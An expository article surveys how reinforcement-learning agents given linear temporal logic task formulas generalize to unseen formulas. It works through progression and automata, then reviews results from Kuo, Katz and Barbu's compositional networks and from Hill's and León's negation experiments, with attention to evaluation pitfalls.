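# How agents trained on logical task specifications handle formulas they have never seen

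## Formulas as tasks, and the ways a formula can be new

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding some outcomes over others. The agent learns a policy, a rule that turns each observation into an action. Usually the reward defines one fixed task, and a new task requires new training. A specification-conditioned agent uses a single policy for many tasks, because the policy takes a description of the task as input along with the observation. After training on enough descriptions, the agent may carry out a task whose description it has never seen, without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot execution.

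One common way to describe a task is with a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for stating what must happen over time, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. LTL is appealing here mostly because each formula has exactly one meaning, a computer can check whether the agent's behaviour satisfied it, and a short program can generate millions of formulas. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with natural-language instructions, for which someone has to build a large training set and matching reward functions by hand for every new environment.

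### Propositions, operators and the training objective

The smallest parts of a formula are atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the environment such as "the agent is in a green zone", or *green* for short. An assignment is the set of propositions that are true at one moment, such as {green}, or the empty set when the agent is in no zone. Four propositions allow 2⁴ = 16 assignments in principle, though the environment may make most of them impossible.

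A labelling function takes the current state of the environment and returns the assignment. Vaezipoor and colleagues compare it to a set of event detectors. In most of this research, the detectors are perfect and the agent does not have to learn them. Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) note in *JAXOLOTL* that all six methods in their benchmark assume an accurate labelling function with access to privileged information about the state. The experiments therefore test whether an agent can act on a formula, but not whether it could tell unaided that it had reached the green zone.

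As the agent moves, the labelling function turns its path into a sequence of assignments, and a formula is either true or false of that sequence. Formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ⇒ (implies), and with four temporal operators:

- X φ, "next": φ holds at the next step.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.
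- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later step.

Small changes in a formula can change the task. F green ∧ F yellow means visiting both colours in any order, while F (green ∧ F yellow) means visiting green first and yellow afterwards. G ¬blue forbids blue permanently, while ¬blue U yellow forbids it only until the agent reaches yellow. Both contain an avoid clause, the part of a formula that forbids a proposition. Some formulas describe endless behaviour. For example, GF blue ∧ GF green is true only if the agent keeps returning to both colours forever.

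Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, state the aim of training in one line:

π* = arg max over π of E [ 1(τ ⊨ φ) ], with φ drawn from ξ and τ from running π on φ.

Here ξ is the sampler that randomly generates training tasks, φ is a formula it generates, and τ is the path that the policy π produces when given φ. The term in brackets is 1 if the path satisfies the formula and 0 if not, so its average is the probability that the agent succeeds on a formula drawn from the sampler. Neglecting a formula that the sampler rarely produces therefore barely lowers the objective, and the objective doesn't measure performance on formulas that the sampler cannot produce. The agent's behavior on those formulas depends on how its network generalizes from training.

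The reward used in training is a proxy for this objective. Vaezipoor and colleagues give +1 when the agent satisfies the formula, −1 when it makes the formula impossible to satisfy, and 0 at every other step. Most methods also discount later rewards, so faster success counts for more. Jackermeier and Abate acknowledge that this can slightly lower the probability of success.

### One formula worked through

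Take the task "avoid blue until green, then reach yellow":

¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow)

It is part of one of Jackermeier and Abate's test tasks. An agent can track its progress through a method called progression, in which a program rewrites the formula after each step so that only what remains to be done is left. The main rule is the one for "until". If ψ holds now, φ U ψ is satisfied. Otherwise, φ must hold now, and the whole until-formula carries over to the next step. The rules give the following for the example.

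| The agent is in | ¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow) becomes | F yellow becomes |
|---|---|---|
| no zone | unchanged | unchanged |
| yellow | unchanged | true |
| blue | false | unchanged |
| green | F yellow | unchanged |

Reaching yellow before green does not count toward the task. Reaching blue makes the task fail unless the agent has already reached green. The entry for green has been simplified. Applying the rule alone gives F yellow ∨ (¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow)), but any path that satisfies the second half also satisfies the first, so the formula reduces to F yellow. Vaezipoor and colleagues use a software library called Spot to make such simplifications after every step.

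The same table describes an automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks progress towards satisfying the formula. This one has four states: the start, "green done, yellow outstanding", success and failure. Each assignment either moves the machine to another state or leaves it in the same one. For tasks without end, the usual machine is a Büchi automaton, which accepts the paths that visit an accepting state infinitely often. Automata can become very large. Jackermeier and Abate give a formula over 11 propositions whose automaton has 656 states, and in the worst case the size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

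A path through the automaton from start to success yields a reach-avoid sequence, an ordered list of subgoals, each with something to reach and something to avoid meanwhile. Jackermeier and Abate define the two sets exactly. For each state on the path, the reach set contains the assignments that move the automaton to the next state on the path, and the avoid set contains those that move it anywhere else. In the example this gives

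(reach green, avoid blue), (reach yellow, avoid nothing).

When a formula allows several ways to succeed there are several such sequences, and the method needs some way of choosing among them.

Methods differ in which of these objects they give the policy. LTL2Action gives it the syntax tree of the progressed formula, with "until" at the root, ¬blue on the left branch and green ∧ F yellow on the right. RAD-embeddings, one of five methods that *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares, gives it a learned numerical summary of the automaton. DeepLTL gives it a reach-avoid sequence. Other methods give it only the current subgoal, "reach green, avoid blue". This makes learning easier but also makes the agent myopic, so it cannot prefer the green zone closer to yellow or avoid a room whose door will lock behind it.

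### How an attempt ends, and where agents make it

For finite tasks, Guo and colleagues report a success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent satisfies the formula, and a violation rate, the share in which it breaks the formula. In the remaining episodes, time runs out first. In the worked example, touching blue before green is a violation, and wandering without ever finding yellow is a timeout. Separating violations from timeouts shows how the agent failed, which a success rate alone does not. A formula such as F (green ∧ F yellow) has no avoid clause, so it cannot be violated and every failure is a timeout. Infinite tasks have no point at which the agent has succeeded, so researchers count violations and visits to accepting states instead.

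Most of the experiments take place in two small worlds that Vaezipoor and colleagues used in 2021. One of them, LetterWorld, is a 7 by 7 grid. Twelve letters, which serve as the propositions, each appear on two squares. The agent sees the whole grid centred on itself and moves up, down, left or right. If it walks off one edge, it reappears at the opposite one. An episode lasts at most 75 steps. The letters take new positions in every episode, so memorising routes doesn't help.

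ZoneEnv replaces the grid with a walled plane and the letters with eight circular zones, two in each of four colours. A simulated robot steers and accelerates with continuous controls and senses the zones by lidar, which measures distance in many directions. In the version by Jackermeier and colleagues, the plane is 6.6 metres across, the zones have a radius of 0.4 metres, and the lidar reports each colour separately in 16 directions. The robot and zones start each episode in random positions, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. Guo and colleagues add a car with two driven wheels and a four-legged robot, which are harder to control.

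These worlds limit which formulas can be tested. The sampler that Vaezipoor and colleagues use for avoidance tasks never repeats a letter within a formula, to rule out contradictions such as ¬a U a. Each step of the form "avoid this, reach that" uses two letters, so twelve letters allow at most six steps. ZoneEnv has only four colours, so long formulas must repeat them. Jackermeier and colleagues point out that at most one proposition is true at a time in either world, because no two zones overlap and no square holds two letters. A task such as F (green ∧ blue) is therefore impossible. Testing tasks like this requires an environment such as Warehouse, from the same benchmark, where a robot can carry a vase and a crate while standing in a marked region.

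### What makes a formula new

Researchers train agents on many formulas in the hope that the agents will learn the parts and be able to recombine them. This idea has an older history in cognitive science, where Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that mental representations have combinatorial structure. Complex thoughts are made of simpler ones, and their meaning depends on the parts and how they are arranged. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn were criticizing connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with neural networks, which in their view was not committed to such structure.

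Later researchers turned the argument into experiments on what trained networks can do, and called the topic systematic generalization. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example that a person who understands "get wood" and knows what iron is will understand "get iron". They also warn that a good score can mislead, because an agent can earn far more than a random walker on new instructions just by navigating well and touching every object quickly, whatever the instruction. So they include instructions that point to a penalised object, on which an agent that follows instructions should do worse.

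"New" covers quite different things, and an agent may cope with one and fail at another. The table gives an example of each.

| What is new | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sample | ¬a U b, ¬c U d and others of that form | ¬a U d |
| A longer sequence | F (a ∧ F b) | F (a ∧ F (b ∧ F (c ∧ F d))) |
| Deeper nesting | ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)) | ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))) |
| More conjuncts | (¬a U b) ∧ (¬c U d) | (¬a U b) ∧ (¬c U d) ∧ (¬e U f) |
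| Another structure | sequences with avoid clauses | ((green ∨ blue) ⇒ (¬yellow U magenta)) U yellow |
| A Boolean combination | F vase, F crate, F region | F (vase ∧ region ∧ ¬crate) |
| A proposition | formulas over blue, green, magenta, yellow | F purple |

A fresh sample from the training sampler is the mildest case of a new formula, and the agent may have already seen it. The avoidance sampler in LTL2Action can produce over 970 million distinct tasks, and Vaezipoor and colleagues accurately say that the majority of test formulas are unseen. But the sampler draws one or two conjuncts (parts that the agent must all satisfy) and gives each a depth of one to three steps. If those numbers are equally likely, one sampled formula in six has a single conjunct and a single step, and only 12 × 11 = 132 such formulas exist. The agent would then meet each of them hundreds of times over 20 million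 training steps, in episodes of at most 75 steps.

Longer sequences often have deeper nesting, because LTL expresses order by putting one temporal operator inside another, but F a ∧ F b ∧ F c takes three visits with no nesting. Nested untils also add an avoid clause at every level, and each clause starts and stops applying at its own time. A network that reads the syntax tree may also be limited in the depth it can handle. The one in LTL2Action passes information up the tree for eight rounds, so a symbol more than eight branches below the root has no influence on the first action. Vaezipoor and colleagues saw no harm from this limit, and suggest this is partly because progression keeps shrinking the formula.

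Extra conjuncts add goals without fixing their order. In Jackermeier and Abate's experiments, a task with three visits in any order has an automaton of eight states, one for each set of visits already made, and each further visit would double that number. If the conjuncts contain avoid clauses, several prohibitions apply at once, and the agent must find an order of visits that violates none of them.

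Whether a structure is new depends on what the policy receives. The test formula in that row of the table, from Jackermeier and Abate, means that until the agent reaches yellow, any visit to green or blue commits it to reaching magenta before yellow. A sampler that produces only sequences and avoid clauses never generates an until-formula with a conditional on its left side, so the syntax tree is unfamiliar to a network that reads such trees. But the shortest path through the automaton is a one-step sequence, reaching yellow while avoiding green and blue. An agent trained on random reach-avoid sequences has practised that, so a policy that receives the sequence gets a familiar input.

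When a Boolean combination is new, the agent knows every proposition in it but has never had to bring about or avoid that combination. A new proposition is harder because the agent does not know one of the formula's parts. The person in León and colleagues' example already knew what iron was, but an agent trained on four colours has no learned representation of the symbol *purple*, and in ZoneEnv it has no lidar channel for purple zones either. Guo and colleagues list adaptation to unseen propositions among the problems that remain underexplored.

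Researchers usually compress all this into two categories. An in-distribution test uses new formulas from the training sampler. An out-of-distribution test uses formulas that the sampler could not produce, or almost never would. The second category mixes several kinds of novelty, as a pair of LetterWorld formulas from Guo and colleagues shows:

- in-distribution: F b ∧ (¬(c ∨ d) U (e ∧ F f))
- out-of-distribution: F a ∧ (¬(b ∨ c) U (d ∧ F (e ∧ (¬f U (g ∧ F h)))))

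The two formulas have the same outer form, but the out-of-distribution one requires five visits instead of three, nests more deeply and has an additional avoid clause. If an agent does worse on it, any of these differences could be the reason, including simply that there is more to do.

### Why a fall with length is hard to read

Suppose an agent achieves any single subgoal with probability 0.97, independently of the others. It then completes two in a row with probability 0.94, five with 0.86 and ten with 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. Because small navigation errors accumulate, we should expect the success rate to fall as the number of subgoals grows, even for an agent that interprets every formula perfectly.

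A rough correction for length is to calculate the implied success rate per subgoal. A success rate of 0.74 at length ten implies 0.97 per subgoal, the same as 0.94 at length two. A success rate of 0.40 at length ten would imply only 0.91, so the greater number of subgoals would not fully explain the drop. The formula's length need not be what makes each subgoal harder, though, because subgoals are rarely independent. Jackermeier and Abate observed that when there are many propositions, training sometimes leaves the policy unable to reach one of them, and every task that needs it then fails. In LetterWorld, an agent that always reached eleven of the twelve letters but never the twelfth would succeed on 83 per cent of sequences of two different letters, but only 17 per cent of sequences of ten, since these usually include the letter it cannot reach. The implied rate per subgoal would drop from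 0.91 to 0.84 even though the longer formulas did not confuse the agent.

The time limit adds to the problem. On the ZoneEnv task that contains the worked example, which takes three visits, DeepLTL needed about 300 steps on average when it succeeded. At that pace, ten visits would fill the 1,000-step episode, and many attempts would time out because the agent was too slow. Counting timeouts separately from violations helps to spot this, but violations also become more likely because each added avoid clause gives the agent another chance to enter the wrong zone.

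A flat curve is also ambiguous, because an agent can do well on longer formulas without generalizing to them. An agent that receives one subgoal at a time never sees how long the formula is, because a separate program tracks its progress through the formula. Progression helps even an agent that reads the full formula. If the agent trained on depths up to three and faces a formula of depth six, the remaining formula has depth three after three subgoals, so only the first half of the task tests anything new. A cleaner comparison would give the same agent the same subgoals as separate short formulas, one after another in a single episode and within the same time limit. Any loss in performance there would be due to navigation, and only the additional loss on the long formula would count as a failure to generalize.

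## Networks assembled from the formula: Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020)

At MIT, Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020) ran one of the earliest tests of whether an agent can carry out formulas longer than any in its training. In *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, they trained agents on formulas of up to ten elements (operators and propositions) and tested them on formulas of up to twenty. Their agent does not use progression, so it has to remember what it has already done. It needs a labelling function only during training, to compute rewards.

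### One sub-network for each operator and proposition

Most specification-conditioned agents feed the formula into a fixed network, but Kuo and colleagues build a new network for every formula. A program parses the formula into its syntax tree and places a small recurrent network at each node. A recurrent network's memory is its hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. The small networks come from a trained collection that has one for each operator and one for each proposition. If the proposition *gem* occurs three times in a formula, the same weights appear at three nodes.

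Take G gem ∧ F factory, which means "always hold the gem, and eventually reach the factory". Its tree has five nodes: ∧ at the root, G and F below it, and gem and factory at the bottom. At each time step:

1. A feature network, which trains together with everything else, turns the robot's surroundings into numbers that every node receives.
2. Each node sends its previous hidden state down to its children through a linear layer, from ∧ to G and F, from G to gem and from F to factory.
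3. Each node updates its hidden state and sends the new one up to its parent through another linear layer.
4. The new hidden state at the root determines the probabilities of the robot's next actions.

The argument that this should generalize starts from the definition of LTL, in which an operator means the same thing wherever it occurs. The agent isn't told what X means or how it differs from *gem*. But the same weights have to serve in every formula that contains X, so a trick that works in only one formula will reduce reward in the others. Kuo and colleagues expect that the simplest solution for thousands of formulas is for each sub-network to compute what its symbol means. An unseen formula is then a new arrangement of familiar parts. The researchers build in by hand the combinatorial structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote about.

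The idea came from the same group's robot planner for English commands, which has one sub-network per word. In *Deep compositional robotic planners that follow natural language commands*, Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020) reported that the planner succeeded on 72% of commands with two concepts, the number in training, and on 50% of commands with five or six. The sub-networks could exchange only attention maps, which mark the parts of the scene that matter. The researchers reasoned that this common format helps the sub-networks for different words work together, even if those words never occurred together in training.

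A later experiment suggests that restricting sub-networks to exchanging attention maps matters a great deal. Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding*, used gSCAN, a benchmark in which an agent follows English commands on a grid. With attention maps, the agent carried out 97% of ordinary test commands exactly, and 95% of those that called their target a "yellow square", a description absent from training. When the sub-networks exchanged arbitrary state vectors instead, these figures were 50% and 4%. The LTL agent's sub-networks also exchange state vectors. The agent learns its training formulas well, but state vectors unlike those seen in training could be causing some of its errors on longer formulas. The LTL experiments did not test this, because none of their comparisons changed what the sub-networks exchange.

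### A sampler that rejects easy formulas

The first of the two test environments, the Symbol domain, has no map. The agent receives a formula over five symbols and chooses which symbols are true at each of 15 steps. Kuo and colleagues removed the map because it can help an agent by accident. For example, the agent cannot pick up a gem by mistake if there is none on the map.

Most random formulas turned out to be trivially easy in this domain. An agent that names one of the five symbols at random at each step satisfies F a with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 0.96. The researchers borrowed a remedy from work on Boolean satisfiability, where random problems have the same weakness. Their sampler works as follows:

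1. It draws a random syntax tree with a random number of elements.
2. It converts the formula to an automaton and counts how many of the possible sequences, up to a fixed length, satisfy it.
3. It rejects the formula if more than 0.0001% of sequences do, which is one in a million.
4. It creates a second formula by replacing a random subtree of the first with a new random subtree, and applies the same hardness test.
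5. It draws sequences that satisfy the first formula and checks them against the second. If more than 10% satisfy both, it rejects the second formula as too similar.

Before the researchers added these filters, a single sequence often satisfied most of the generated formulas. An agent could have learned that sequence, ignored its instructions, and still passed most of a test containing only unseen formulas. A high zero-shot success rate is therefore weak evidence of generalization unless we also know how well an agent does without the formula.

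The hardness filter also affects which kinds of formula remain. A formula with at most ten elements can hardly rule out all but a millionth of sequences unless some part of it, such as an "always", constrains nearly every step. A plain sequence like F (a ∧ F b) is far too permissive to pass. The Symbol formulas are therefore quite unlike the "reach this, then that" tasks that Vaezipoor and colleagues and most later researchers use.

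The second environment, the Craft domain, is a simplified version of Minecraft on a 7 by 7 grid, with gold, silver, grass and gems to collect and a workbench, tree, tool shed and factory to visit. The robot moves in four directions and has a "use" action that picks up or drops an item. Unlike in the first environment, most random formulas here are impossible to satisfy, because the robot needs time to get anywhere. For instance, G gem requires holding the gem from the start, which is feasible only if the robot begins next to it.

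Kuo and colleagues therefore rewrite each proposition p that the robot has to make true as closer(p) U p, meaning "get closer to p until you reach it". G gem then requires the robot, at every step, either to hold the gem or to be getting closer to it. To make this feasible, they also give the robot its distance to p, counted in grid steps. They argue that this does not make zero-shot generalization easier, since the robot still has to understand the whole command. That seems right about the logic, but the robot can tell from the distance whether it is approaching its target, and presumably when it has arrived, so in Craft it has more help with perception than the absence of a labelling function suggests.

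### Formulas up to twice as long

The training sets contained 10,000 formulas for Symbol and 4,000 for Craft, and the agent trained on shorter formulas first. This curriculum helps because more sequences satisfy a short formula, and because its shallower network makes it easier to work out which part caused an error. The agent received a reward of 0.1 for each step consistent with the automaton, and this reward shrank if the automaton stayed in the same state. Reaching an accepting state earned 1, and a violation earned −1. Formulas could have one to ten elements, but the sampler rejected most of the short ones, and the average was about nine in Symbol and eight in Craft.

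The three test sets had formulas of 1 to 10, 10 to 15 and 15 to 20 elements. The first is an in-distribution test, although Kuo and colleagues call all three "out of domain". They verified that none of its formulas occurred in training. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent makes no error and is in an accepting state after 15 steps.

The researchers compared the full agent with three reduced versions. The first replaces the tree with a recurrent network that compresses the formula into a single vector of 32 numbers. The second has the tree but no memory. The third never receives the formula. Kuo, Barbu and Katz (2021) repeated the experiments in an extended version of the paper, *Compositional RL Agents That Follow Language Commands in Temporal Logic*, with three runs per agent and 100 formulas in each test set. The table gives the success rate from 2020 first, then the average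 from 2021.

| Domain and agent | Training formulas | Unseen, 1–10 | Unseen, 10–15 | Unseen, 15–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol, full agent | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.39 / 0.42 |
| Symbol, no tree | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.74 / 0.84 | 0.39 / 0.48 | 0.23 / 0.27 |
| Symbol, no memory | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| Symbol, no formula | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.12 / 0.10 |
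| Craft, full agent | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.67 / 0.82 | 0.52 / 0.72 | 0.57 / 0.64 |
| Craft, no tree | 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.36 / 0.47 | 0.31 / 0.44 |
| Craft, no memory | 0.43 / 0.24 | 0.31 / 0.23 | 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.19 / 0.18 |
| Craft, no formula | 0.43 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.51 | 0.38 / 0.48 | 0.31 / 0.44 |

The Symbol results are more informative. The full agent handles unseen formulas of familiar length nearly as well as its training formulas, but loses more than half of its success rate when the length doubles. Navigation can't explain the drop, because the Symbol task involves none, and longer episodes can't explain it, because every sequence has 15 steps. Accumulating errors don't explain it either. If every node of the tree carried the same independent risk of error, a success rate of 0.90 at nine nodes would fall to 0.86 at thirteen and 0.81 at eighteen, but the researchers observed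 0.60 and 0.39. The automata also grow, from an average of 4.2 states to 6.7, but the same calculation by state predicts about 0.85 for the longest set. The agent therefore seems to interpret long formulas less well, although some of them may also be stricter than the short ones.

The tree helps with longer formulas but doesn't solve the problem. In the 2021 runs, the agent without a tree was six points behind the full agent on short unseen formulas and fifteen points behind on the longest. However, the two agents differ in memory as well as structure. The assembled network has a hidden state at every node, so its memory grows with the formula, while the other agent encodes every formula in 32 numbers.

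The agent needs memory because it has to work out its own progress through the formula. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues point out that this makes the learning problem partially observable, and therefore harder than when a program progresses the formula. Their recurrent baseline borrows the use of memory but not the tree.

The agent that never receives the formula shows how well the filters worked. In Symbol it observes nothing except perhaps its own output, and at test time it always takes its preferred action, so it presumably writes the same sequence every time. That sequence satisfied roughly one formula in eight, even though the sampler had rejected every formula satisfied by more than one in a million sequences. The diversity filter compares a formula only with the one it was mutated from, so it can still overlap with others in the set. Still, one in eight is a large improvement, since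 a single sequence could satisfy most of the formulas before filtering.

In Craft, the agent without a formula succeeded on between 31% and 51% of formulas. The full agent's 64% on the longest formulas in 2021 is only 20 percentage points better than ignoring the instructions. On the two longer sets, the agent without a tree did no better than the agent without a formula, so it gained no measurable benefit from reading the formulas. Longer Craft formulas also don't require much more of the agent. The average number of nodes more than doubles, from 8 to 18, but the average automaton grows only from 3.4 states to 4.4. This may be why success in 2020 rose from 52% to 57% between the two longer sets, but the rise could also be chance. In 2021, the full agent's results on formulas of 10 to 15 elements had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the three runs.

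### How many training formulas are enough

Training the Symbol agent on 10,000 formulas instead of 1,000 raised its success rate on unseen formulas of similar length from 65% to 90%, though it learned both training sets about equally well. In Craft, going from 1,000 to 4,000 formulas raised this rate from 59% to 70%. Kuo and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to the Symbol results and predicted that success would approach 100% at around 24,000 training formulas, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁰ formulas of length ten.

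I would not put much weight on that prediction.

A logarithmic curve has no upper limit, so it eventually passes 100% regardless of how the agent performs. It is least reliable as it approaches 100%, where the hardest formulas remain. The prediction also covers only formulas of the training length.

Related work on supervised learning suggests that more training data alone would not be enough for networks to handle longer formulas. In *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks*, Hahn, Kreber and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers on a task much like Symbol, in which the network takes an LTL formula and outputs a sequence that satisfies it. Their random-formula experiments used 800,000 training formulas over five propositions, filtered for size but not for difficulty. The Transformers generalized to much longer formulas when the input encoded each symbol's position in the syntax tree,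 but not when it encoded only the symbol's position in the written formula. This supports the decision to give the network the tree, though these Transformers learned from a solver's answers rather than rewards.

### A robot arm and three blocks

The 2021 version adds a continuous environment called Fetch, in which a simulated robot arm moves a red, a green and a blue block into and out of a tray. A typical task is to put the red block in, take it out, and then put the green block in. Kuo and colleagues trained the agent on eight formulas with one or two such events, and tested it on two formulas per test set, with 50 runs each.

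| Formulas | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Training, one block | 0.36 |
| Training, two blocks | 0.12 |
| Unseen, 1–2 events, one block | 0.41 |
| Unseen, 2 events, two blocks | 0.01 |
| Unseen, 3–4 events, one or two blocks | 0.08 |

None of the reduced agents exceeded 0.05 on any set. The full agent often failed because its arm, while moving one block, pushed another out of reach or off the table, which made the next event impossible. The design does not make this agent myopic, since its network contains the whole formula at every step. But the reward does not show which mistake caused a failure, and Kuo and colleagues suggest that more specific feedback would help, such as a signal that the blue block must stay on the table because the robot needs it next.

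The Fetch results provide little evidence about generalization, because the agent had barely learned the two-block tasks it trained on. The one encouraging figure, 0.41 on unseen one-block formulas, comes from only two formulas.

### New symbols and a later re-test

Every proposition needs its own sub-network, so a new symbol requires adding and training one. Kuo and colleagues present this as an advantage because the collection grows by only one sub-network per symbol, and they expect more symbols to make the problem only slightly harder. However, they tested only five symbols in the Symbol domain. The agent also cannot execute a formula containing a new symbol zero-shot, because the sub-network for that symbol is still untrained.

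In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) returned to this architecture because they knew of no other earlier method that handles many tasks without a known labelling function. They trained it on 10,000 formulas that require several sequences of visits in parallel, then tested it on formulas with longer sequences and with more sequences in parallel. These tasks have no avoid clauses, so the average return equals the success rate.

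| Environment | Training formulas | Longer sequences | More sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft-like grid | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| FlatWorld, a plane with coloured zones | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

Longer sequences caused most of the drop in performance in one environment, and additional sequences caused most of it in the other, so neither kind of novelty is consistently harder for this architecture. LTL2Action, with a perfect labelling function, scored at least 0.98 in all six cases. Part of the difference may be due to training, since Pannacci and colleagues did not use the original agent's intermediate rewards or curriculum.

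They also trained the agents on tasks with a proposition to avoid throughout. On the grid, the assembled network's average return was 0.03 even on the training formulas, compared with 0.99 for LTL2Action. Because a violation counts as −1, a return near zero could mean that most episodes timed out or successes and violations cancelled out. Either way, the agent had not learned to combine reaching with avoiding, so its similar scores on the larger avoidance tasks do not measure generalization.

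## Negation from a few examples: the experiments of Hill and of León

Every avoid clause contains a negation. A neural network can learn to follow "not" with the words it was trained on and still be unable to apply it to other words. Two research groups have measured how many training examples it takes to overcome this. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind gave an agent short English-like commands (*Emergent Systematic Generalization in a Situated Agent*, 2019). León and colleagues at Imperial College London used a small temporal logic and found that far fewer examples than Hill's agent needed can be enough if the vision network suits the environment and training stops at the right moment.

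### "Find something that is not a box"

Hill's agent sees a simulated room from a first-person view and chooses among 26 actions for moving, looking and handling objects. In the negation experiment, two different objects stand at random places in the room. When told "find a box", the agent earns a reward by approaching the box and fixing its gaze on it, and when told "find not a box", it must do the same with the other object.

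The researchers trained the agent on positive commands for all objects, but on negated commands for only some of them. They then tested it on negated commands for eight objects held out from the negated training, including a racket and a teddy. The agent had already learned the word "racket" and had practised "not" with other words, so "find not a racket" only required it to combine the two.

| Objects negated in training | Accuracy on those objects | Accuracy on held-out objects |
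|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

Picking one of the two objects at random would be right 50% of the time. With six training objects, the agent did worse than that, so when told to find something that was not a racket, it usually went to the racket. Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned each negated phrase as a list, with "not a candle" meaning any of the other five training objects. Such lists work perfectly in training but don't help with "not a racket". The agent knew the word *racket* from positive commands, which may be why it went to the racket.

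Positive commands generalized much better. After learning to find 43 objects and lift 31 of them, the agent could lift the other 12 almost without error. After practising with about 20 objects, it put held-out ones on a bed or a tray with over 90% accuracy. León and colleagues summarize Hill's findings as showing that generalization takes about six instructions for positive commands and about 100 for negated ones. The 100 comes from the table above, but the six is a rougher figure. When Hill and colleagues cut the putting task to three training objects, accuracy on seven held-out objects was only 63%.

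Much larger models have the same weakness if their training lacks negated examples. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5, a robot model that takes camera images and English commands. After fine-tuning on positive commands alone, it succeeded on 2.6% of negated ones, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". The researchers then added a few layers and trained them on negated commands, which raised success to 88%. However, they tested the model on the same set of negated commands they had used in training, so this increase does not show that it can negate something new.

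### A small task language, one subtask at a time

León and colleagues call their language Task Temporal Logic. Its smallest tasks are to reach an object (*wood*), to reach something other than that object (*wood∼*), and to reach either of two objects (*wood ∨ iron*). A semicolon puts tasks in order, and ∪ marks a choice between longer formulas. The negation sign follows the object because, when the researchers put it in front, agents that received their instructions as pictures concentrated on the positive tasks first, which could stall learning.

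A program, the symbolic module, splits each formula into subtasks and passes them to the neural network one at a time. Take one of the test formulas:

((wood ; grass) ∪ (iron ; axe)) ; workbench ; toolshed∼

1. The program lists the two sequences that satisfy the formula. One is wood, grass, workbench, toolshed∼, and the other is iron, axe, workbench, toolshed∼.
2. Since the sequences start with different objects, it merges their first steps into a single subtask, wood ∨ iron.
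3. If the agent reaches wood, the program discards the sequence that starts with iron and gives the agent grass as its next subtask.
4. It continues in this way until no subtasks remain or time runs out.

The program relies on a labelling function to detect which object the agent has reached, and the network never receives a subtask that names more than two objects.

The agents trained in two grid worlds. In one, modelled on Minecraft, the instruction appears as an extra row of tiles at the top of the agent's view, so "get iron" is shown as a picture of iron. A new object needs no new word because the agent can match the picture to the map. In the other world, MiniGrid, instructions are text and the objects are coloured shapes. The agent has to learn the words, so it practises positive instructions with every object, as in Hill's experiment. It practises negation and disjunction only with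 the training objects.

In both worlds the agent always occupies the same place in its own view, which seems to matter a great deal. In the first version of the paper, *Systematic Generalisation through Task Temporal Logic and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), León, Shanahan and Belardinelli reported that agents shown the full map barely beat a random walker even on training tasks. Hill and colleagues had found that centring the view on the agent in a grid version of the putting task raised accuracy on held-out objects from 40% to 60%.

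The training set contained either 6 or 20 objects. With 6, the agent practised 42 instructions: 6 positive, 6 negated and 30 disjunctions. In the Minecraft world, the researchers set aside 6 more objects for validation and another 6 for the final test. They checked the agent on the validation objects at intervals during training and kept the best-performing weights. They trained each agent five times.

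### Instructions that point to the wrong object

The agent receives +1 for reaching an object that fits the instruction and −1 for reaching one that does not, and it loses a little reward at every step. Reaching a wrong object does not end the episode, so an agent that ignores its instructions and touches everything can still score well. On a map with one right and one wrong object, it would average half a point before step penalties, because half the time it gets +1 first and half the time it gets −1 and then +1. An agent that follows its instructions perfectly would average one point before the same penalties. Because these penalties add up, a quick agent that ignores its instructions can outscore a slow one that follows them.

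León and colleagues test whether an agent follows instructions or ignores them by using binary choice maps, which contain just two objects, one rewarded and one penalised. Each instruction is either reliable, pointing to the rewarded object, or deceptive, pointing to the penalised one. If the deceptive instruction is "something other than copper", for example, the agent earns the reward by reaching copper and loses a point by reaching the other object. Deceptive instructions should lower the score of an agent that follows instructions and make no difference to one that ignores them.

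The researchers trained two agents on six Minecraft objects, one with a vision network from Atari research and the other with a vision network designed to fit the grid. They scaled scores so that a random walker gets 1.0. On ordinary test maps, the Atari network scored higher, with 2.87 against 1.80 for the grid network. On binary choice maps with negated instructions, the Atari network scored almost the same whether the instructions were reliable (3.82) or deceptive (3.81), while the grid network's score fell from 2.20 with reliable instructions to 0.44 with deceptive ones.

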